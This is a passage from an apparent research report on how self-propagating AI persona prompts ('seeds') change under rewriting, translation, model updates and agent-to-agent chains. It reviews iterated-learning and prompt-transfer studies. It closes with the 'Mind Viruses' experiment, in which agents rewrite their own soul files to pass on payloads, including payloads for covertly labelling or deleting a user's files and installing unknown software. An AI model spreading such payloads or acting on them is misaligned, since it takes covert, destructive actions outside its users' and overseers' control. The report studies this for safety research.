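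Chains through several languages lost 0.034 to 0.038 per round on average, about as much as Mistral alone lost through Thai. With four intermediate languages in each round, the score fell to 0.054 after ten rounds, partly because each round contained five translations instead of two. Adding a third, slightly larger model to a chain with two intermediate languages slowed the loss a little.

In tests on 30 news articles with Llama, a lower temperature and a stricter prompt both reduced the loss of facts. At a temperature near zero, translations through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 they kept getting worse. A likely explanation is that once a text comes back unchanged from a round trip, greedy decoding will keep returning it unchanged. Temperature matters more here than in verbatim copying because a translator has many acceptable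 words to choose from. The stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, preserved more facts than a simple request to translate but did not prevent all loss.

The researchers also ran chains in which the models rephrased 30 news articles in English, which is closer to what happens when a user asks for a new version of a seed. The wording quickly drifted from the original. The facts disappeared more steadily, and the loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and current large models would probably preserve more.

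### Average loss per step

A single error rate can misrepresent results like these, because the rate of loss can change over the course of a relay. In the long document relays, GPT 5.4 scored 72.9 after 20 interactions and 58.7 after 100. If the score is treated as the percentage of the document kept, the average loss was about 1.6 percent per interaction over the first 20 (0.729^(1/20) ≈ 0.984) and about 0.27 percent over the next 80, roughly a sixth of the earlier rate. At a constant loss of 1.6 percent, only 21 percent of the document would have remained after 100 interactions.

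One reason is that some documents are more fragile than others. In 14 percent of the standard runs, GPT 5.4 made an error in the first edit-and-undo pair that lowered the score by at least 10 points. If every later pair had carried the same risk, 78 percent of runs would have had such an error by the end of the tenth pair, but only 55 percent did. Fragile documents tend to break early, leaving the ones the model handles well. The relays also reused the same few edits, so later rounds often repeated operations that had already done their damage.

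Loss slowed even more sharply in the translation chains. With four intermediate languages, the score fell from 1 to 0.054 in ten rounds, an average loss of 25 percent per round, and then only to 0.04 over the next 90, when there was little left to lose. Loss can also slow because a text has moved close to a form that the model tends not to change. A rate from the first few copies therefore overstates the later loss, and an average over a long chain understates the loss from the first rewrite, which may be the only one a seed goes through.

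### Harmless rewording and loss of function

The error rate for wording can differ from the error rate for function, as the recipe scores in the document relays illustrate. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms or reordering the ingredients did not lower the score, but changing 200 grams to 800 lowered it a lot. General-purpose similarity measures are bad at separating harmless changes from serious ones. Laban and colleagues found that measures based on shared characters or words penalised harmless rewording, while measures of overall meaning gave high scores to documents with serious errors. GPT 5.4, used as a judge, also tended to give scores that were too high.

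A seed's function is to call up the intended kind of persona and get people to pass the seed on. The direct test is to run each copy in many new conversations and compare its results with the original's. If a reworded copy does equally well, the changes in it are neutral.

The error rates for wording and function can differ widely. At 99.9 percent accuracy per token, a 500-token seed averages half an error per copy, and 39 percent of copies contain at least one. If only one error in ten affects how the seed works, about 5 percent of copies are damaged. If all damaged copies fall to the same low score and the rest keep their parent's score, the slope of offspring score on parent score, b, is 1 minus the damaged fraction, or about 0.95, even though more than a third of the copies are inexact.

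That result assumes damage is equally likely whatever the parent's score. If seeds spread because of odd phrases that models tend to smooth out, the best seeds would lose the most when copied, and b could be much lower.

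## Directional drift: why rewritten text moves toward what the model favours

Training makes some wordings more probable than others, so when a model rewrites a seed, it tends to replace phrases it rarely writes with ones it writes often. If a thousand users ask the same model for a new version, they may get a thousand different texts, but many of the changes will go in the same direction. Unlike undirected copying error, this shared preference shifts the average version, and the next rewrite shifts it again.

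### Convergence to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a bias leads in the long run. They studied chains of people who each learn a language from the previous person's utterances. Every learner starts with a prior, the probability they give each possible language before hearing anything. After hearing some utterances, they update it with Bayes' rule:

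P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a language, d is the set of utterances and P(h) is the prior. P(d|h) is the probability that a speaker of h would produce those utterances, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all languages, weighted by the prior. The result, P(h|d), is the posterior. The learner picks a language at random according to the posterior and speaks it to the next learner.

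Griffiths and Kalish proved that the starting language eventually stops mattering. Far enough down the chain, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability.

Suppose, for example, that seeds come in two styles, plain and mystical, and the prior is 80 percent plain and 20 percent mystical. Each learner sees one phrase from the parent text, and nine phrases in ten match the style of their source. The posterior for mystical is about 0.69 after a mystical phrase, from (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and about 0.03 after a plain one. A mystical parent therefore produces a mystical copy about 63 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03), and a plain parent produces one about 9 percent of the time. The table shows the probability of a mystical text over ten generations.

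| Generation | Chain begun from a mystical seed | Chain begun from a plain seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

The gap between the columns shrinks to 53 percent of its previous size in each generation. If we score mystical texts as 1 and plain ones as 0, that figure is also the slope b in the regression of offspring on parent. Griffiths and Kalish derive it as the second eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. This eigenvalue determines how quickly the influence of a chain's starting text fades.

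More accurate copying slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If 99 phrases in 100 matched their source, the gap would take about 11 generations to halve instead of about one, but both chains would still end at 20 percent. This is because the prior affects every copy, while the original seed provides evidence only for the first.

Rewriting takes longer to erase a text's original features when there are many of them. According to an abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Bayesian learners who must set n yes-or-no features converge in a number of generations that grows no faster than n log n, which grows slightly faster than n.

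Texts still vary after the chains converge to the prior. Each chain in the example keeps switching between styles and spends about a fifth of its time on the mystical one, but the starting seed no longer affects which style appears.

### Assumptions that may fail for language models

The proof assumes that a chain can get from any language to any other. Griffiths and Kalish call a language that learners never leave a "sink", and where a chain with several sinks ends up depends partly on where it began. Exact pasting makes every seed a sink, so the result applies only to regenerated text.

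The learners must also sample from the posterior. If the learners in the example always chose the more probable style, they would adopt the style of whatever phrase they saw. They would miscopy each style one time in ten, and so end up half plain and half mystical. With a prior of 95 percent for plain, one mystical phrase would never outweigh the prior, and every chain would end up plain. Always choosing the most probable option can therefore erase a bias or exaggerate it. Low-temperature decoding resembles this rule, but it favours the most probable next token, which may not produce the most probable whole text.

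In the proof, all learners share one prior, and each learns only from the one before. In practice, users switch models, merge prompts and go back to old versions. They also keep some versions and drop others, so selection might hold a population of prompts away from the prior.

It is also unclear whether a model rewriting a prompt is doing anything like Bayesian inference. A model may have different biases when it paraphrases a seed and when it invents a new one, so there may be no single prior to converge on. The theorem is a reason to expect drift toward a model's preferences, but experiments are needed to measure how strong the drift is.

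### Telephone games with language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran an early set of such experiments. They gave a model a text written by a person, passed its output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 generations. The instruction was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it to write a new text, or to continue it. They used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, and ran five chains for every combination.

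They scored each text on four properties. A classifier rated its toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), and a word-based program rated how positive it was. An index based on sentence length and hard words measured difficulty, and a character count measured length.

Perez and colleagues located attractors by fitting a straight line that predicted a property's value at generation 50 from its value in the original text. They defined an attractor's strength as 1 minus the line's slope. This slope reflects the effect of b over 50 generations, so even a strong attractor may come from only a weak pull per copy. If b were 0.95 in every generation, the slope after 50 would be about 0.08 and the strength about 0.92.

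Attractors were strongest when the models were told to continue the text, weaker when they were told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it fell quickly to nearly zero. Rephrasing had little effect on how positive the texts were. Attractors also differed between models, with texts getting shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

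The first generation could be a misleading guide to later ones. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one generation, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine.

Asking a persona to write a fresh seed is closer to "take inspiration" than to "rephrase", so a lineage of seeds written this way should drift faster than one that users only reword. The estimates have limits. With both Llama models, the positivity scores settled into two clusters, which a single straight line cannot describe. The models tested are also old, and none of the four properties shows whether a seed still produces its persona.

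Averages over many chains can also hide what happens in a single chain. Earlier in 2024, Perez, Léger and colleagues, in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, followed one story through 50 generations. It changed in bursts, with pauses when the model passed it on unaltered. From generation 14 to 41, the versions stayed in one region of similar content, which the researchers thought might be an attractor. An observer who saw only those generations might have credited the stability to faithful copying. The word "magic" lasted almost throughout the chain, while "learn" disappeared after the first few generations. The researchers called these results preliminary, and one chain cannot show how common such pauses are.

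*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, a 2026 paper on models that process their own output, warns that an apparently stable cluster may result from chance in sampling or the wording of the instruction.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrase

Later work found that repeated paraphrases often alternate between two forms. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. Each version tended to resemble the one two steps back more than the one just before it. In their example, GPT-4o-mini opened a sentence with "In this way", changed it to "In this manner" and then back.

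Wang and colleagues scored this tendency to cycle as 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two steps apart, so identical versions would score 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The researchers tried to break the cycles by choosing at random among four instructions, alternating among four models and raising the temperature, but the cycles persisted. Replacing words with synonyms in 5 percent of the text after each round barely changed the score. Swapping words around lowered it from 0.77 to 0.62.

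The paraphrases also grew more predictable. Llama 3 8B gave increasingly high probabilities to successive versions written by other models, so the models seem to favour similar wordings. A lineage that moves between such models could still drift.

Part of the effect may come from the method. At every step, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the one with the highest probability, which makes the text more likely to settle into a cycle. Choosing a candidate at random, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use, weakened the cycles.

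The cycles differ from convergence to a shared prior because each sentence settles into its own pair of wordings and mostly keeps its meaning, so sentences on different subjects remain different. Repeated paraphrase would probably remove an unusual turn of phrase that made a seed popular. An instruction that the user should name the persona might survive, because it is part of the meaning.

### Mutation without selection

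Selection can also make texts in an evolving population more alike. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection in *Mutation Without Variation* to isolate the effect of a model's changes. They asked models to mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each valid new program replaced its parent, whether or not it worked better, until the chain had accepted 300 changes.

The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. For comparison, the researchers ran another 150 chains with a classical method from genetic programming, in which software replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code. They counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but replace details, such as a left or right turn, with general labels.

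The classical method visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain. The median chain with the language model visited only about 10 skeletons, and 87 percent of the model's chains visited fewer than 20, so most changes returned to a structure the chain had already visited. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs, often two, much as the paraphrases did.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the instructions 30 times each. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, close to the classical method, while asking for "a small mutation" produced 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons. Similar instructions could also give different results. On the smallest starting program, five requests for slight or minor changes each gave only 4 distinct programs in 300 steps, while a request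 for "minor but meaningful modifications" gave 41.

The seven models tested also varied widely. At one extreme, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Each model ran only once per instruction, so the ranking is uncertain, but models clearly don't always produce a narrow range of mutations.

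The comparison with the classical method is somewhat unfair to the models. The classical method can replace a whole section of code, which can be a much bigger change than a model makes when asked for a small one. A random method that swapped only single actions or directions would never change the program's original skeleton. The programs are also written in a tiny specialised language, and the researchers did not check how the programs behaved.

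For prompts, the study's more important limit is that it counts how many forms each chain visits but does not test whether chains that start from different programs end up at the same forms. A chain that keeps returning to a few forms near its starting point has little variation for selection to act on, but its forms still reflect where it started.

### Reconstruction or inheritance

Researchers of human culture have argued for decades over whether selection can work on things that people rebuild each time they pass them on. Cultural attraction theory, associated with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, holds that ideas last mainly because people's minds transform them in similar ways. *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2008) distinguishes preservative processes in transmission from constructive ones. If a persona keeps its style only because the model would produce that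 style anyway, its stability comes from construction rather than inheritance.

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, had replied to an earlier version of this argument, in which Sperber and the anthropologists Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer claimed that transmission is too inaccurate, and attractors too strong, for selection to matter much. Henrich and Boyd accepted both premises but used three mathematical models to show that the conclusion does not follow.

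In one model, two strong attractors create distinct types that selection can act on. Each person holds an idea with a value between 0 and 1, and learners shift the value they observe toward the nearer end. People with higher values are slightly more likely to have imitators. The population soon splits into a group near 0 and a group near 1. After that, the attractors change values very little, and the weak preference for higher values determines which group grows. If those at 1 attract 5 percent more imitators, their share rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 90 generations.

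This reply works only if there is more than one attractor. If a model pulled every seed toward the same persona, selection would have no second type to favour. Even with several attractors, selection can only act on forms that the model already tends to produce, which is like keeping the best of fifty seeds. For selection to be cumulative, small improvements within a type would also have to survive rewriting.

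Another of Henrich and Boyd's models shows how a group can correct individual errors. Each learner observes ten people, misjudges each person's idea 20 percent of the time and adopts the idea that seems most common. The population's error is at most about 2 percent. A user might gain the same protection by reading ten versions of a seed and writing down what most of them share, but would not gain it by asking a model to rewrite a single seed.

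The remaining model is the most relevant to improvement over many generations. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, but a typical copy falls short by an amount α. Copies also scatter, and β measures how widely, so an occasional learner surpasses the person they copied. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A consistent bias (α) lowers average skill, while scatter (β) raises it, because the next generation copies the best of the varied results. If α is 5 and β is 1, average skill rises only in groups of at least 84. Doubling β lowers this minimum to 7, and halving it raises the minimum to more than 12,000.

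Rewriting by a language model may combine a large α with a small β, which is the worst case here. The repetitive chains in *Mutation Without Variation* suggest little scatter under many instructions, although nobody has estimated α or β for prompts. The α and β model also makes assumptions that favour selection, namely that everyone can identify and copy the best performer and that α stays the same however good the performance becomes. If the pull instead grows with distance from an attractor, as in the formula for the limit set by bias, progress eventually stops.

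Both views allow personas to be stable and widespread, but they predict different patterns. If attraction is the main cause, unrelated seeds should lead to similar personas, and deleting a popular seed should make little difference because others would soon produce the same persona. If selection acts on inherited differences, families of seeds should keep their own quirks, and those whose quirks help them spread should grow at the expense of the rest. Both processes can also operate together, with the model setting the general type of persona while lineages differ in the details.

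### Testing lineage memory

To separate these views, researchers can start chains from different texts and check whether they can still tell the chains apart many generations later. For example, they could start ten chains from each of 20 seeds on the same subject and have the same model rewrite every text once per generation with the same instruction. They would then score the texts at generations 1, 5, 20 and 50 on a trait that affects spread. If chains from the same seed are no more alike than chains from different seeds, the seed no longer affects that trait. Shuffling the labels that link chains to seeds would show how much resemblance to expect by chance.

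Existing experiments give partial answers. Perez and colleagues fitted slopes that directly measure lineage memory for their four properties, and found little of it for toxicity. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, a 2026 paper, similarly compares five runs over ten generations. The average difference between the runs' language, on a scale where 0 means identical, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. The paper interprets this as convergence toward a shared prior. Filtering the output for quality slowed the convergence, which suggests that selection can partly offset it. No one has yet reported such a test for the traits that make personas spread.

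A negative result at generation 50 would not prove that selection has no effect. With b at 0.9, only about 0.5 percent of an initial difference would remain by then if nothing else acted on it, but selection in every generation could still hold the average well above the attractor. Researchers should therefore report how quickly initial differences fade as well as whether any remain.

Chains might also stay distinct only because they fell into separate attractors early on, with each attractor then undoing any further change. That would not be enough for cumulative selection, which needs new differences to last as well as old ones. Researchers could check for this by making a small change to a text halfway down one chain, leaving a matched chain unaltered, and measuring how many generations pass before the two are indistinguishable.

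## Changes of model: the same text, different behaviour

Even a perfect copy of a seed can produce different replies from the original if it is used with a different model. This can happen when a company updates the model behind its chatbot, or when a user pastes the seed into another company's chatbot. An update affects every lineage on that model at once.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes several such changes in GPT-4o after its release in May 2024. OpenAI withdrew one update in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users protested. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Two people who pasted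 the same seed into "GPT-4o" on different dates may therefore have used different models.

### Mutation or a change of environment

A change of model can alter how every prompt behaves without altering any prompt's text, much as a change of climate affects how all the plants in a region grow but not their genes. A mutation, by contrast, alters the inherited text of one individual, and its descendants keep the alteration. If a seed scores 8 for persuasiveness on the old model and 5 on the new one, it should score 8 again when a user pastes it back into the old model.

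The comparison with climate no longer holds once the new model rewrites the seed. Suppose the persona, now scoring 5, writes a spore that describes its milder manner. On the old model that spore might score only 6, and so would exact copies of it. The new model's effect has become heritable, and later generations inherit it as they would a mutation. The change will probably go in the same direction in every lineage the new model rewrites, since each text moves toward that model's tendencies.

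To tell which has happened, a researcher can run the current text on the old model and see whether the old behaviour returns. For GPT-4o, outsiders can no longer do this properly. Developers could once use the same version as ChatGPT through the API, the interface that connects other software to the model, but OpenAI removed that version in February 2026. Wu notes that the newest fixed version dates from November 2024, before the spring 2025 updates, when Lopez's cases multiplied. Fans also consider the remaining version worse than the one they lost, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion*.

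If a researcher scores parents before a model update and their copies after it, the update's effect shows up as transmission bias in the Price equation, even if every copy is exact. Scoring the parents again on the new model avoids this mistake.

Some changes of model are arguably mutations even when the text stays the same. If users pass on a seed together with advice about which model to use, later users inherit the choice of model along with the words, and someone who changes the advice alters only one lineage. An update that a company imposes on everyone is different because it affects all lineages.

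### When the better prompt becomes the worse one

An update that changes the ranking of the seeds can mean that the one selected earlier is no longer the best, which would not happen if the update weakened every seed equally. Biologists speak of a genotype-by-environment interaction when the effect of a genetic difference depends on the environment. The hypothetical table below shows how many working copies two prompts leave per generation.

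| Prompt | Copies left on the old model | Copies left on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |

After four generations on the old model, one copy of A has become 81 and one copy of B has become 16, so A makes up 84 percent of the population. The company then replaces the model, and the 97 prompts produce 113 copies in the next generation, or about 1.2 each. An even mixture of A and B would have produced 1.5 each, so four generations of selection on the old model have made the population worse at spreading on the new one.

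All the copies are exact, but the slope of offspring fitness on parent fitness across the change of model is −1. If a parent left one more copy than its rival on the old model, its offspring leave one fewer than the rival's offspring on the new model. Fitness is no longer heritable in the sense that continued improvement requires.

On the new model, B overtakes A in the third generation, with 128 copies to A's 81. This can happen only if someone kept B. A forum that had kept only its most popular seed would have just A, whose number of copies no longer grows.

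### How well prompts transfer between models

Most measurements of transfer come from prompt optimisation, in which software tries many versions of a prompt on one model and keeps the best ones. Researchers then run those versions, unchanged, on other models.

*APO-DD* (2026) tested optimised prompts for sorting the messages of a busy group chat into separate conversations. One set consistently beat the starting prompt on Qwen3.5-9B but did worse than it on Gemma-4-12B in most configurations. Another set generally kept its advantage.

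Other results are mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for solving chess puzzles between models in 49 pairings. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, prompts borrowed from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 percent on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts for five reasoning tasks on DeepSeek-V3. The gains were smaller on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, and a few prompts did worse than the originals.

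Transfer can also be partial. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) evolved sets of ten standing instructions to make models' answers more varied and original. The set from a small Qwen model improved all six measures on two much larger Qwen models. But instructions from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave the small Qwen model only 64 to 67 percent of the diversity gain it got from its own instructions.

How widely a prompt works may depend on the model used to shape it. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as possible for each of six models. The version shortened for gemma-2-9b scored 96.7 percent on average when used with the other five models, while the version for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five. A persona that condenses itself into a few symbols might also fail on other models, because the short text may depend on what one model fills in.

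These studies probably exaggerate the effect of changing models in one respect, because the highest-scoring of many prompts usually owes part of its score to luck and would tend to score lower in a fresh test even on the same model. They also mostly compare a prompt with a baseline, whereas selection depends on how competing prompts rank against one another. None count how often people passed a prompt on, and most compare separate models rather than successive versions of one.

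### Notes that one model writes and another reads

A spore is closer to a set of stored notes than to an optimised prompt. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested such notes with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model wrote notes summarising 48 invented histories, and both models then answered 160 questions per history from each set of notes. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training.

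| Model reading the notes | Accuracy with Llama's notes | Accuracy with Qwen's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Both models did better with Qwen's notes here, so the ranking did not reverse. Changing the reader while keeping the notes the same moved accuracy by less than 4 points, while changing the writer moved it by 10 to 13, so in this experiment differences in the text mattered more than differences in the model reading it. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 percent of the errors with notes to information lost when the notes were written, and rewriting the notes in the new reader's style recovered nothing.

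The loss was also hard to undo. When a model rewrote the notes using only the notes, it never regained 90 percent of the accuracy that the reader got from freshly made notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, but Llama ran out of room before finishing any. A user who keeps old transcripts as well as a spore can therefore sometimes go back to an earlier stage of the lineage.

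The experiment measured factual recall. A persona's tone might depend more on which model reads the notes, because notes usually describe tone only briefly and the model has to supply the rest.

### How stable personas are within and between models

*Stable Personas* (2026) instructed models to play people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and scored them over 50 separate conversations. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in the characters' questionnaire answers and 89.5 percent in observers' ratings. The choice of model accounted for 0.3 percent and 2.6 percent respectively, and variation between otherwise identical conversations accounted for about 7 percent.

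The small effect of changing models in those figures depends on how different the personas were. A character with severe symptoms is easy to tell from one with mild symptoms on any model. But the same moderate persona averaged 15.7 on Claude and 22.1 on GPT OSS, and the severe one averaged 25.8 on Llama and 31.3 on Gemini. Two versions of one seed that differed by only a point or two would be much harder to tell apart across models, which is the grain problem again.

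Some models also keep to a role better than others. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) repeated its tests five times on each of five models and found large differences in how consistently the models answered in character. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that users also reported a companion's personality drifting within a single version of a model, in 22 percent of the discussions about models. Unannounced updates could explain this, but so could chance or the user's mood.

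### Lopez's seed and glyph trials

Unlike this research, Lopez's informal trials in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* used seeds found in circulation. The seeds produced the right sort of persona about half the time, even though she ran them on ChatGPT 5, which users considered less "emergent" than GPT-4o.

The result does not support a reliable estimate of how well seeds transfer. Lopez did not report how many she tried, and she judged success by her own impression. If she had tried six and three had worked, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 12 to 88 percent. She also did not report how well the same seeds worked on GPT-4o, or how often ChatGPT 5 produced such a persona without a seed. It is also unclear whether half the seeds worked reliably or all of them worked half the time. Selection could favour the more reliable seeds only in the first case,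 because in the second all the seeds would be equally reliable.

In her other trial, Lopez showed five models a message made almost entirely of emoji and other symbols, and told them only that it was intended for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 found a call for minds to be free of restrictions, and something about reflection, healing and working together. Kimi-K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination while machines help people think. Claude Sonnet 4 denied that it meant anything. Lopez concluded that the message carried some meaning but that "the fidelity is rather poor".

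Even the shared meaning may come mostly from the ordinary associations of the symbols rather than from the persona that wrote the message. A broken chain, for example, suggests freedom to almost any reader. The test used a single message, Lopez picked out the common themes herself, and she had no plain-language original to compare them with. Still, it suggests that a seed written in symbols would depend more on the model reading it than a seed in plain English would.

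### What users moved when GPT-4o was withdrawn

The withdrawal of GPT-4o led many users to try moving a persona to another model. After the model's first removal in August 2025, *Large Language Lovers* (2026) collected interviews, survey answers and Reddit posts from people with AI companions. Those who moved a companion generally copied its memory logs and custom instructions into Claude, Grok, Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat or a model on their own computer. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) lists character descriptions, chat logs, personality prompts and memory snapshots among the things users saved.

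By the final retirement, users were publishing instructions for moving their companions to other models. *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (PC Gamer, 2026) describes a guide that recommended Claude Opus 4.5. The guide's writers had to use separate software to recreate their companion's voice. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that others tried to keep the old model by building their own versions of it through the API.

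Users mostly complained of a lost manner of speaking, and seldom of missing facts. One interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* said that her companion on Grok made all the same remarks as before but was "maybe a little less poetic". A woman known as Rae said that the newer ChatGPT refused to act like her companion, Barry, and was "really rude" (The Star, 2026). She moved his memories to a platform she had built, where he seemed different, like someone back from a long trip (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss*).

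The software around the model can also affect a persona's behaviour. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) studied users in China who rebuilt their companions on other platforms after new national rules. Some called the result "still him" and others "a copy" or "a stranger". One transfer preserved the persona and its history, but the companion no longer sent messages unprompted, which made its presence feel different.

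Wu's analysis of X posts with the hashtag #keep4o gives some idea of how common these complaints were. Of 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3 percent were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 31 percent cited its style or the quality of its replies, and 28 percent cited the lack of an equivalent. A language model classified the posts. The hashtag attracted people who opposed the model's retirement, so the sample probably misses users who moved a persona and were content with the result.

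None of these sources compared a persona's behaviour before and after a move under controlled conditions. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a technical project, moved an agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5 and verified that its identity record was identical, but did not test broadly whether the agent still behaved the same way.

Users also changed the copied files. *Large Language Lovers* describes users repeating familiar phrases to bring a companion back after an update, and revising its instructions when the new model did not behave as the old one had. They changed the text to keep the behaviour constant, so comparing only the files would overstate how much the persona had changed. If they share the revised instructions, other users inherit adjustments made for the new model.

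## Chains of agents: what survives many generations

The people who moved their companions off GPT-4o did the copying themselves and could judge the result. AI agents, which are models that use tools and work with little supervision, can pass texts to one another without anyone checking. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed texts passed between agents for up to 20 generations. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads any agent adopting it to pass it on. Their chains resemble a lineage of seeds more closely than repeated edits or paraphrases do, because a text is passed on only if the next agent adopts it.

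The starting text is called a payload. Six payloads carried ideologies: love of whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, AI supremacy, and the dominance of China, the United States or Germany. Four others carried actions: writing an advert for a cryptocurrency, secretly adding a label to a programmer's files, deleting a user's files, and installing software from an unknown source.

### How the chain works

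Each agent had an isolated workspace with an empty memory file and a "soul" file. The software inserted the soul file into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of a session. By default, this file held the general guidance on helpfulness and care that comes with OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

The researchers started a chain by putting the payload in one agent's soul file and connecting that agent to a fresh one. Each had ten turns, in which it could send messages, edit its own files or ignore the other agent. The researchers then wiped the conversation and kept the files, so the payload could continue only if the new agent had saved it there. Another model read those files and counted the agent as infected if they reflected the payload and would probably lead the agent to spread it in its next session. The researchers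 then paired infected agents with fresh ones and discarded the rest.

If every infected agent met several others, the number of runs would grow exponentially, so the researchers fixed the number of encounters per generation and divided them evenly among the infected agents. With ten encounters and two infected agents, for example, each would meet five fresh agents. The share of encounters that end in infection is an estimate of p, the chance that an infected agent passes the idea on in one encounter. The idea should spread exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than two if p is 50 percent.

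This design makes later generations less independent than they look. If only two agents are infected at some point, all later copies descend from those two agents' versions, including any accidental changes they made. The published error bars treat the previous generation as fixed, so they understate how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated a whole chain.

### Scoring the spread and the idea separately

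In the main ideological chains, which ran for up to ten generations, an agent counted as infected if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if it had lost the original ideology. The researchers measured the ideology separately by letting an infected agent look through its files and then asking it indirect questions about the subject, such as how to shut down a group of outdated AI agents. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for no sign of the ideology to 2 for a clear expression of it.

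With a single score that required the original ideology for infection, a chain whose message had changed would have looked like one that had died out. In this report's terms, the infection rate measures an important part of fitness, and the answers measure fidelity at the level of meaning.

Some payloads kept most of their ideology for ten generations, but others lost it while continuing to infect new agents at much the same rate. The clearest cases were among six payloads that the researchers had developed for a different experiment, in which agents worked together on code and did not have to survive a wipe. Three of the six reached the tenth generation, but their ideology scores were low from the start and tended to fall. The whale payload lasted only a few generations, and the payloads on AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect even the first new agent.

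The surviving messages could be very different from the originals. A payload on AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent's mind as real. One on American dominance began as a claim that agents depended on American technology and ended as a note that they depended on a common type of processor and operating system. An AI supremacy payload turned into routine upkeep of a set of rules while the agent waited for humans to give it goals.

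Papadopoulos and colleagues give two causes for these changes. First, agents were often reluctant to overwrite the default soul file, so they merged the payload with the file's advice about being helpful. Every fresh agent had the same default file, so each generation could dilute the message again. If each agent passed on a file that was half incoming text and half default, the payload's share would fall to about 0.1 percent after ten generations (1/2^10). Second, agents retold the message in their own words, usually condensing it and often making it more acceptable to themselves. The same directional drift occurs in chains without selection, but here the retold text also had to persuade its reader.

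Nothing in these long chains rewarded an agent for keeping the ideology, so its loss is not surprising. The steady infection rate is harder to interpret. Agents may have reliably inherited whatever made the text spread. Copying may instead have damaged many versions, which then dropped out of the chain and left the average unchanged. Or the model may have readily accepted almost any message of the kind it tended to write. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the infection rates of individual parents with those of their offspring, because the slope b cannot be estimated from an average that stays level across generations.

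### Selection for exact copying

The researchers then developed new ideological payloads in the chain itself. A language model, Kimi K2.5, revised the candidates, and the researchers kept those that best combined spreading with preserving their ideology over two generations. Many of the selected payloads still lost their ideology in longer chains.

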